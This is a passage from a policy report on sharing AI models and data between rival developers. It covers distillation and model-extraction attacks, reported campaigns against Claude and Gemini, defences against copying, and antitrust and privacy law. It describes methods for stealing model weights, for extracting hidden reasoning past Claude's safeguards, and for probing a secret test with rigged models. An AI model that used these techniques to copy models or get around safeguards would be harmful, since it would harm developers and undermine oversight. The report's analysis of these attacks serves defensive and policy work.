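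## Can the shared asset be copied from its outputs?

Output leakage is what a party can learn about a hidden asset from the asset's outputs. Even a perfectly secure chip can't rule it out, because the chip has to return results. If company B sends questions to company A's model inside an unbreakable enclave, B never sees the weights, but it may be able to train a similar model on the answers.

Supporters of pooling think the parties can keep outputs too small for the asset to be worth copying from them. Critics reply that useful outputs are seldom that small, and that American developers report their models' abilities are already being copied this way.

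### Three ways to learn from results

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, copies some of the original's skills but not its weights. The copy may be much smaller.

Parameter extraction recovers the weights themselves. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by one secret number and adds another. If it answers 5 to an input of 0 and 8 to an input of 1, it must multiply by 3 and add 5. Nobody has recovered a whole frontier model this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024), using the numerical scores that OpenAI's service gave for possible next words. OpenAI and Google then restricted access to such scores. Withholding scores doesn't always prevent extraction. In 2025, Carlini and other colleagues showed how to recover nearly a million weights of an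 image-recognition network from only the label it gave each picture, though that network was thousands of times smaller than a modern language model.

Membership inference is a way to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. If hospitals train a model only on scans from patients with a rare cancer, an insurer that can tell someone's scan was among them learns that this person has the cancer.

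Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in a model's training data, works poorly on large language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used far more computing power for its attacks than earlier studies had. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attacks still identified the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for random guessing. The risk is greater for hospitals, because a model trained many times on a small set of records usually reveals more about them.

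### What the mechanisms leave open

| Mechanism | What it protects | What a rival can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted intermediary | The files it holds | The results it reports |
| Contract | Nothing physically, though it can forbid training on the answers | The answers, if the rival breaks its promise unnoticed |
| Secure enclave | Weights and questions while the program runs | Every answer the approved program releases |
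| Secure multi-party computation | Each party's input | The final result |
| Split model | Each party's part | The complete model's answers, as training material for a replacement |
| Federated learning | The raw data at each site | The shared model, which may reveal whether a record was in the data |

Open release makes the weights public, so anyone can examine the model without limits. If the developer kept the training data secret, this makes membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in that data) easier.

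Most of these mechanisms provide the first of the five guarantees a sharer wants, that inputs stay secret. The second, that outputs reveal little, depends on what the parties agree to release. A cryptographic proof that B learned only the answers does not protect A if the answers are what B wanted.

### What American developers reported

In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gave much larger numbers and added more companies.

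| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

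Most of these campaigns targeted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, coding and ability to work as an agent. The totals depend on when Anthropic counted. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a June letter to US senators put Alibaba's exchanges at nearly 29 million between April and June.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a smaller campaign, of more than 100,000 prompts, that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google noticed the campaign while it was under way. It did not say who was responsible, but attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

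In a February memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, The News reported. In September OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

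### What the accused replied

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not answer a Chinese newspaper's request for comment about Anthropic's letter. DeepSeek had written earlier, in material published with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model in September 2025, that it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages it collected contained some.

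China's commerce ministry called the American agencies' accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes its spokesperson as describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. That is true, and Anthropic agrees, but it doesn't address the accusation that the companies used false accounts to distil models whose owners had forbidden it.

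Tian Feng, a Chinese expert, dismissed Anthropic's letter as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime, where Tian used to run a research institute, of distillation. Anthropic also has an interest in the dispute, because it competes with these companies and uses the distillation campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

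### How much the copies owe to distillation

The reports are good evidence that Chinese companies collected answers on a huge scale, but they don't measure how much higher the companies' models scored because of them. NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The campaigns do show how much the companies wanted the answers, and a company would hardly collect 151 million exchanges if they were useless.

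The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but readers can't tell from the advisory.

Not every exchange is a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

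When Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July, researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). The September reports partly answer the first objection but do not refute the second, since a company can distil a competitor's model and also make its own discoveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted in October that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

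To settle the question, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. DeepSeek has done something close to this with its own models. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1, and the model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by trial and error, it solved 47%. R1 solved 79.8%. Distillation therefore closed most of the gap between the trial-and-error model and the much larger R1, but a developer needs more than distillation to overtake the model it copies.

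### How many answers a copy needs

A capable model can learn a lot from very few answers. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, each with a worked solution from a Gemini model, and trained an open-weight Alibaba model on different selections of them. They tested the resulting models on a 30-problem competition.

| Training material | Problems solved |
|---|---|
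| None (the original model) | 8 |
| 1,000 solutions chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000 solutions chosen for difficulty, variety and quality | 15 |
| All 59,000 solutions | 16 |

The Gemini model solved 18. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two could be luck, but the rise from 8 to 15 is large. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

Alibaba's model already had a good deal of mathematical knowledge, so the solutions probably taught it to apply that knowledge step by step more than they taught it anything new. A weaker model would need many more solutions. In a pool, the companies best able to benefit from a few answers are therefore the direct competitors, which already have strong models.

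It is less clear how far the gains spread beyond the subject of the questions. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but improved little at tasks the answers didn't cover. By contrast, Anthropic reports from its own recent research that a copy gained dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when few of the exchanges concerned those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic published no figures, but its finding is about current models that reason at length, unlike ChatGPT in 2023. If Anthropic is right, A can't protect its model by letting B ask only about chemistry.

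### Limits on questions

The simplest defence is to limit how many questions a rival may ask, but this works badly for a public service. In Anthropic's February figures, 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 each. A limit low enough to stop the copying would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

A pool is easier to control because A knows its partner is B and can count B's questions. But A has to set a tight limit on them. B might need 1,000 questions for a fair safety test, and *s1* shows that 1,000 well-chosen answers can be enough to improve a rival's model. The danger is greater if B only pretends to test safety and chooses questions whose answers are useful for training.

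### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

Developers can also withhold a model's full reasoning, which is the most instructive part of an answer. Claude and Gemini now show a summary of their reasoning instead, which still lets a customer follow the argument but gives a student model fewer steps to imitate.

Hiding a model's reasoning and showing only summaries makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. In one case Anthropic describes, a developer sent more than twelve thousand test requests to try to obtain Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the developer used what it had learned for a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added protections, but it hasn't published a measurement of how much less a model learns when trained on summaries instead of the full reasoning.

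Stronger safeguards on one model may just lead a copier to switch to another. Zhipu gave up on copying the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. This is one reason developers share warnings through the Frontier Model Forum.

A developer can go further and alter the answers. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing a model's words so that a reader can still use the answer but a student model learns less from it. The student models did learn less, but the original answers also became somewhat less accurate. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions defences that can degrade a student model's performance, and the American agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. Neither approach suits a pool, because if B is testing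 A's model, it needs the answers that A's customers would get, and altered ones would make the test worthless.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. If B trains on A's watermarked answers, B's model may pick up the pattern, which would let A detect the training but not prevent it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports detecting such training with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

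A watermark that passes from a model's outputs into a copy trained on them would help with contracts, which deter a breach only if the owner has a fair chance of proving it. But Pan, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that a determined copier can remove the watermark and keep most of what its model learned. A watermark is therefore better evidence against a careless partner than against one that expects an investigation.

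### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects individual records by adding random noise to a result or to the training of a model. A method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) measures how much one record can affect the result. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that record.

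Suppose several hospitals pool their records and report how many patients had a certain complication. The true count is 100 with Anna's record and 99 without it. With an ε of 0.1, the program adds noise with an average size of 10, so it might report 93 or 112. Any reported number is at most 1.105 times as likely with Anna's record as without it. An insurer who thought there was a 50% chance that Anna had the complication can be at most 52.5% sure after reading the report.

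Each additional report weakens the protection. If the hospitals publish ten such reports with fresh noise each time, ε adds up to 1 and the insurer could become as much as 73% sure. After fifty reports, that limit is above 99%. The hospitals therefore have to decide in advance how many results they will release.

Noise also makes models worse. Google judged VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model it trained with noise and released in September 2025, to be about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. It found no sign that the model had memorised its training text. The model's ε of 2 applies to each training passage of 1,024 tokens, so the guarantee is much weaker for a fact that appears in hundreds of passages.

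Differential privacy hides single records but preserves what is true of the data as a whole, which is its main limitation for competitors. In a pool of taxi firms, it could hide one passenger's trip, but not one firm's discovery of heavy demand near the hospital at six in the morning, which is what its rivals want to know. It also doesn't prevent distillation, because the noise is meant to leave a model's general abilities intact.

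### What a single score gives away

A test that returns only a score leaves little to copy, but a dishonest party can still use the score to learn about the questions. Suppose A wants to know what is in B's secret test of 1,000 questions. A submits a model that answers normally when a question mentions viruses and writes nonsense otherwise. If the score is 212, A learns that at least 212 questions mention viruses. A can then submit another rigged model to do the same for nerve gas.

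B could do the same to A by writing 1,000 questions that probe one feature of A's training. The parties can guard against both tactics by fixing the model and the questions before the test and allowing only one run.

Repeated scoring can produce misleading results even if nobody submits a rigged model. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on a popular public ranking before it launched Llama 4. A developer that can test many versions and publish the best result will look better than it is. To limit this problem in machine-learning competitions, Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 that a new score be reported only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin.

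### Which results leak least

The size of a result, measured in bits, limits how much it can reveal. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The table shows the most a rival could learn from one run of a 1,000-question test.

| What the rival sees | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| One score from 0 to 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 bits |
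| A choice of A, B, C or D for each question | 2,000 bits |
| A written answer of 1,000 tokens to each question | about 17 million bits |

The last row assumes that the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Real text carries much less information than this maximum because words are partly predictable, but it still carries far more than any score. If the rival also sees the model's reasoning, it gets more text, and of the kind most useful for copying the model.

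A pass or fail result, or a single benchmark score, is the safest output for direct competitors to exchange, because no rival can rebuild a model from it. Even that little information can do harm, since a "fail" on a test for dangerous abilities could delay a product and benefit a competitor. Lists of matching threat reports are the next safest, if each side limits what it can look up. A model trained on pooled data reveals more, and open-ended answers from a frontier model reveal the most.

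Some tests need the model's written answers, because a grader has to read them to judge whether, say, instructions for making a poison would work. But a competitor doesn't have to see those answers. Google let the nonprofit AVERI grade Gemini's answers, and AVERI has no model of its own to train on them. Two rivals could also run an automatic grader inside the enclave and release only the total score, if they can agree on a grader they both trust.

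## Does the law allow competitors and regulated firms to pool?

A pool can be illegal even if no member learns another's secrets. Suppose two AI companies run a program in a secure enclave that reads their confidential sales records and outputs the price each company should charge. The companies have fixed their prices, even though the enclave keeps each company's records hidden from the other.

Competition law depends mostly on what a pool does, while the rules for banks, hospitals and defence contractors depend more on who can see the data. Hiding the data makes some of those rules easier to follow and others harder.

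### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, has banned every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover nearly any contract, since a company that promises its chips to one customer can't sell them to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban applies only to unreasonable restraints.

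Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. A plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend themselves by showing their prices were fair. The Justice Department can also prosecute these agreements as crimes, and managers can go to prison for up to ten years.

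Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harms in three steps.

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or delaying products.
2. The companies show that it also helps competition, perhaps because it lets them offer something that none could make alone.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

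Technology that hides data helps at the third step. Developers looking for a copier's payment card could exchange their full customer lists, but a court would find private set intersection much easier to accept.

Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than many engineers would expect. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 because defendants can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They wouldn't need that argument to warn each other about a thief, since each could still compete as hard as before.

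A pool can also break the law by keeping rivals out. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a pool through which American newspapers shared their reporting, because its members could block local competitors from joining. Cohere could make a similar complaint if the largest AI developers pooled something it needed and refused to let it join.

Customers and competitors can sue as well as the government, and if they win, they receive three times their losses.

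### Article 101 in Europe

European law reaches similar results through Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. If the object is to restrict competition, as with price-fixing, the European Commission doesn't have to prove any effect. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

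An agreement that would otherwise be prohibited is still allowed if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave enough competition in the market.

Companies in an AI pool could probably show technical progress, but they would find it harder to show that every restriction was necessary, especially if they could have shared less by using an enclave or an intermediary. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors recommend that members of a data pool receive only what they need. They suggest having sensitive information handled by an independent trustee or a "clean team", a small group of employees kept apart from the company's commercial decisions.

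Two American developers that sell in Europe have to satisfy both systems, and an exemption passed by Congress would not bind the Commission.

### The guidelines that disappeared

From 2000 to 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said they would normally leave a collaboration alone if its members together had no more than 20% of the market, and joint research if at least three other independent groups could do similar work.

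The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered them out of date, and did not replace them. The FTC voted three to two for the withdrawal, and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against it.

In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should contain. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the research institute RAND and several other organisations urged them to cover AI security, but by August the agencies had issued no guidance on it. Antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in November.

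The largest developers probably lost less than smaller ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together have far more than 20% of any plausible market for leading models, so they could not have relied on the first safe zone. They might have qualified for the second, since Meta, xAI and others do similar research. Two start-ups with 2% of the market each would have qualified for the first.

Companies can still ask the agencies about a particular plan. In 2014 the Justice Department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a service for companies to exchange cyberattack reports anonymously. The reports were technical and unlikely to reveal prices or business plans. A threat exchange between AI developers looks similar. According to Just Security, however, such answers often take months, which is too slow when an attack is under way.

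Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a formal research venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the agencies, they risk paying only actual damages instead of triple. This could suit a lasting project with written contracts, such as the model that NVIDIA and Mistral are building together, but it doesn't suit an engineer who wants to phone a counterpart at another company today.

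### Agri Stats, the intermediary as defendant

The Justice Department's case against Agri Stats shows that exchanging information through a third party doesn't make the exchange legal. Agri Stats collected figures on prices, costs and output from American meat processors and sent them detailed reports. The department sued in September 2023, alleging that processors used the reports to raise prices and hold back supply. Participating processors sold more than 90% of the country's broiler chickens.

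The department sued only Agri Stats, not the processors that supplied the data. It argued that organising the exchange was itself a violation of Section 1. The company had removed the processors' names, but the department alleged that the reports were detailed enough for processors to work out whose figures they were reading. It also alleged that Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to meat buyers, who could have used them to negotiate. Agri Stats denied wrongdoing, and in 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case.

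An intermediary between AI developers would be safest if it avoided information that could help rivals compete less, such as how many customers each developer has, how many chips it has ordered or when it will release its next model. It could more safely share a warning about a stolen payment card, which doesn't help a developer set prices. A body that tests unreleased models automatically learns some of the sensitive information. If its staff told OpenAI that they were busy in March because Google had booked a test, they would reveal part of Google's plans.

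Averages do little to hide each member's figures when there are few members. If two developers report their spending on computing and the intermediary publishes an average of 20, a developer that spent 14 can work out that its rival spent 26. The two American antitrust agencies used to have a policy on exchanges of price and cost data in health care. They normally accepted an exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. They withdrew the policy in 2023.

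Pooling data to train a model can raise the same problem. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents using private data from competing landlords, even though no landlord had to see another's records. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models only on private data that was at least twelve months old. A pool that used federated learning to recommend prices would face the same legal risk, even if every record stayed with the firm that held it.

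### The 2026 bill

Four members of Congress, two from each party, proposed a special rule for AI on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would create an antitrust safe harbor, which is a legal rule that shields defined cooperation between competitors. It would apply to six risks:

- a hostile state or a company it controls steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
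- AI substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with serious consequences
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits a hostile state.

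The hostile states are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The bill would let companies exchange information about these risks and help each other reduce them. Help includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the bill would cover much more than threat reports. For example, one developer could lend another a secret test for biological weapons skills, or the chips to run it on.

The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, although an insubstantial part of their conduct could serve other purposes. A company that received help would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The purpose requirement would rule out most pools of training data and any joint commercial model. Safety methods would be harder to classify, because a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it a better product.

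Under the bill, companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval or have to wait for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The notice would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

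### How much the safe harbor would protect

A company could still be sued, because the bill creates a defence rather than a ban on lawsuits. The company would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. It would therefore need good records of what it shared and why, which are expensive to keep but cost less than triple damages.

The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their case, or if they had acted in good faith but were likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by delaying a model that would have helped defenders.

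A summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, one of the sponsors, lists price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. But the bill's own list of exclusions, which also covers exchanges of price and cost information, applies only to the part on information and assistance, not to the part on coordinated delays. Companies that delayed a model to keep prices high would still fail the test of exclusive purpose, but a delay meant to serve both safety and profit would be harder to judge. The summary also suggests that companies must notify the department before any coordinated action, whereas the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

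The proposal became more generous to companies over time. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version dated 18 June, required companies to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, and allowed either agency to go to court. It protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay. Five weeks later, the bill protected the actual agreement to delay and gave the FTC no role.

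### Where the bill stands

The safe harbor was not law on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors had tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, and reports differ on how far they got.

An unnamed source told Bloomberg in September that the proposal had been added to the defence bill, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured it earlier in the year, before negotiations.

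The Congressional Record of 13 July 2026 shows only that Schiff and his Republican co-sponsor, Jim Banks, submitted the text as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. It lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could take it up but had not adopted it. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the bill in June. If that version had already contained the text, the senators would have had little reason to submit it in July. Negotiators may have agreed to include it later.

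The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, but its announcement doesn't mention the safe harbor. Even if the negotiators kept the safe harbor, developers could not yet rely on it, because both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

### Does uncertainty stop useful sharing?

Supporters of the bill argue that companies' lawyers block cooperation that the law probably allows. The Just Security article, written by people who helped the sponsors with the bill, says that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason they don't cooperate more. A researcher who finds a flaw in a competitor's model may give up if calling that competitor requires weeks of legal review. Start-ups have even less money for such reviews.

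The best evidence is Meserole's testimony to Congress that members of the Frontier Model Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. So the exchange on copying attempts exists, but its members may be able to tell each other about a copier without agreeing on a response. If they all agreed to close the copier's accounts, for example, a plaintiff might call it a boycott.

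Meserole's members would benefit from legal protection, and companies sometimes blame the law when they don't want to cooperate anyway. But in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that antitrust advice had made companies hesitant to share information about cyberattacks. The agencies announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing, yet Congress still passed a safe harbor in December 2015. The safe harbor is temporary and covers ordinary cybersecurity. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*).

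### Does anyone need an exemption?

In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google, and compared their cooperation to that of airlines. The bill's sponsors, however, list Google as a supporter.

Lehane spoke three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems. Amodei wanted antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he called this his personal opinion (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's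 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

These critics fear that the largest developers will use safety to protect their position. If the four leading companies all waited six months before releasing a new model, none would lose customers to the others, and they could keep selling their old models without cutting prices. Smaller rivals might catch up during the delay, so the leaders would also have a reason to make those rivals wait too.

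The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies needed protection to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. Most of the published answers, all anonymous, opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That history is a strong objection to a broad exemption for slowing down, but a weak one to sharing threat reports, and much of the debate confuses the two. The experts might have answered differently if they had been asked about sharing threat information, such as a list of stolen payment cards.

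The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that several existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

But guidance from the agencies can't stop a private lawsuit. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a claim that the four had illegally coordinated a slowdown, at the expense of paying subscribers. The claim doesn't establish whether they had an agreement, but it shows that OpenAI was sued despite its confidence about the law.

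The choice between guidance and a safe harbor can determine whether a developer shares, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose sharing is worth 10 to a developer. It sees a 1% chance of a government case that would cost 300 and a 4% chance of a private case that would cost 200, so its expected legal costs are 3 + 8 = 11 and it doesn't share. Guidance that removed the government risk would lower the costs to 8, and the developer would share. If sharing were worth only 5, guidance wouldn't be enough, but a safe harbor that also halved the private risk would lower the costs to 4, and the developer would share.

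Guidance is probably the better first step for threat reports, because the agencies could issue it without Congress and withdraw it if companies abused it. If developers still refused to share, Congress could protect information and assistance without protecting agreements to delay, because the bill's two parts don't depend on each other.

### Personal data that stays encrypted

A regulated firm has to follow rules that protect people outside the pool, such as patients and account holders. The main European one is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. If a hospital encrypts a patient's scan, the GDPR still applies to the hospital's use of it, because the hospital can decrypt it. The hospital needs a legal basis for using the scan and has to tell patients who will receive their data.

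It was less clear whether the same data are personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which didn't have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the Board had not told people that Deloitte might receive their comments.

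The court ruled that coded data may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people they concern. But the Board knew who had written the comments, so it had to tell them that Deloitte was a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

In a pool, this helps the recipient more than the sender. An AI developer that received coded scans and had no way to identify the patients might escape most of the GDPR's duties, but the hospital that sent them would keep all of its own. The same reasoning may apply to one random share of a record in secure multi-party computation, though the court did not consider that case. A developer that could easily obtain the second share would have a weaker argument.

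European data-protection authorities have been more specific about sending data abroad. In 2021 they accepted split processing to protect personal data from a foreign government, provided that no single recipient could reconstruct the data and the authorities in the countries involved couldn't combine the parts. But they could find no adequate technical protection for data that a cloud company needed to read, if the company's government had excessive powers to demand that data. An enclave falls between these cases, because the chip reads the data but the cloud company is not supposed to.

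### A hospital

Encryption matters less under American health law than it did to the European court. Under the privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a company that handles identifiable patient records for a hospital is a "business associate" and must sign a contract limiting how it uses the records. The health department's 2016 guidance applies this even to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. A hospital that uses a cloud enclave for patient records therefore needs such a contract with the host, even though the host can't read them.

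A hospital that loses properly encrypted records generally doesn't have to report a breach, as long as the key is safe.

Whether a pool is legal also depends on its purpose. If two hospitals want a developer to train a commercial model on their records, they usually need the patients' permission or have to remove identifying details first. Under HIPAA, they can do the latter by removing 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers, or by having an expert confirm that the risk of identification is very small. An enclave can limit the use of the records to the agreed training, but it doesn't remove the need for permission.

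Federated learning, which keeps the records at each hospital, avoids some of these problems. But the finished model may create new ones, since membership inference may reveal whose scans it was trained on. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it is insignificant. A small diagnostic model might fail that test, and each hospital that received a copy would then hold personal data from the others.

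The EU has also created an intermediary by law. Under the European Health Data Space, public bodies will decide who may study health records. Most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. Researchers will have to work in a secure processing environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data. If a public body approves the purpose, a company will be able to train a model there on records from many hospitals without the hospitals having to trust the company or each other.

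### A bank

Banks have clearer permission to pool data for fighting crime than for most other purposes. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American financial institutions from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, if they have registered and follow its rules. They may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report about a customer. A new EU regulation will allow similar information-sharing partnerships from July 2027. Pools like Swift's fraud trial therefore have a legal path that a shared model for choosing profitable borrowers would lack.

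A bank's supervisor also wants to inspect the systems the bank relies on. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to give rights of access, inspection and audit to the bank, an auditor it appoints and the supervisor. American supervisors can likewise examine many companies that perform services for banks.

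A supervisor's need to examine a model can conflict with the purpose of an enclave, which is to keep the model's weights secret. Suppose a developer lends a bank a fraud model, sealed so that nobody at the bank can read the weights. If the model blocks thousands of honest customers, a supervisor may want to examine it to find out why. The developer may refuse to let the bank or its auditor copy the weights, since the auditor could also work for a competitor.

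The parties could agree in advance that the supervisor may run its own tests inside the enclave and read detailed logs of the bank's decisions. They could also leave a copy of the weights with an escrow agent for use in an investigation. The EU rules don't specify whether a chip's signed report of the code it is running would satisfy an auditor, so a bank should ask its supervisor before relying on one.

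Cryptography makes inspection harder still. If ten banks each hold one random share of a fraud score, no single bank can show a supervisor how the group reached it. Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect, so a bank has a reason to prefer them even when a secret model performs slightly better. The bank must also plan how to leave a supplier of an important service without disrupting its business, which is easier with a downloaded model because the bank can keep it if the supplier closes.

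### A defence contractor

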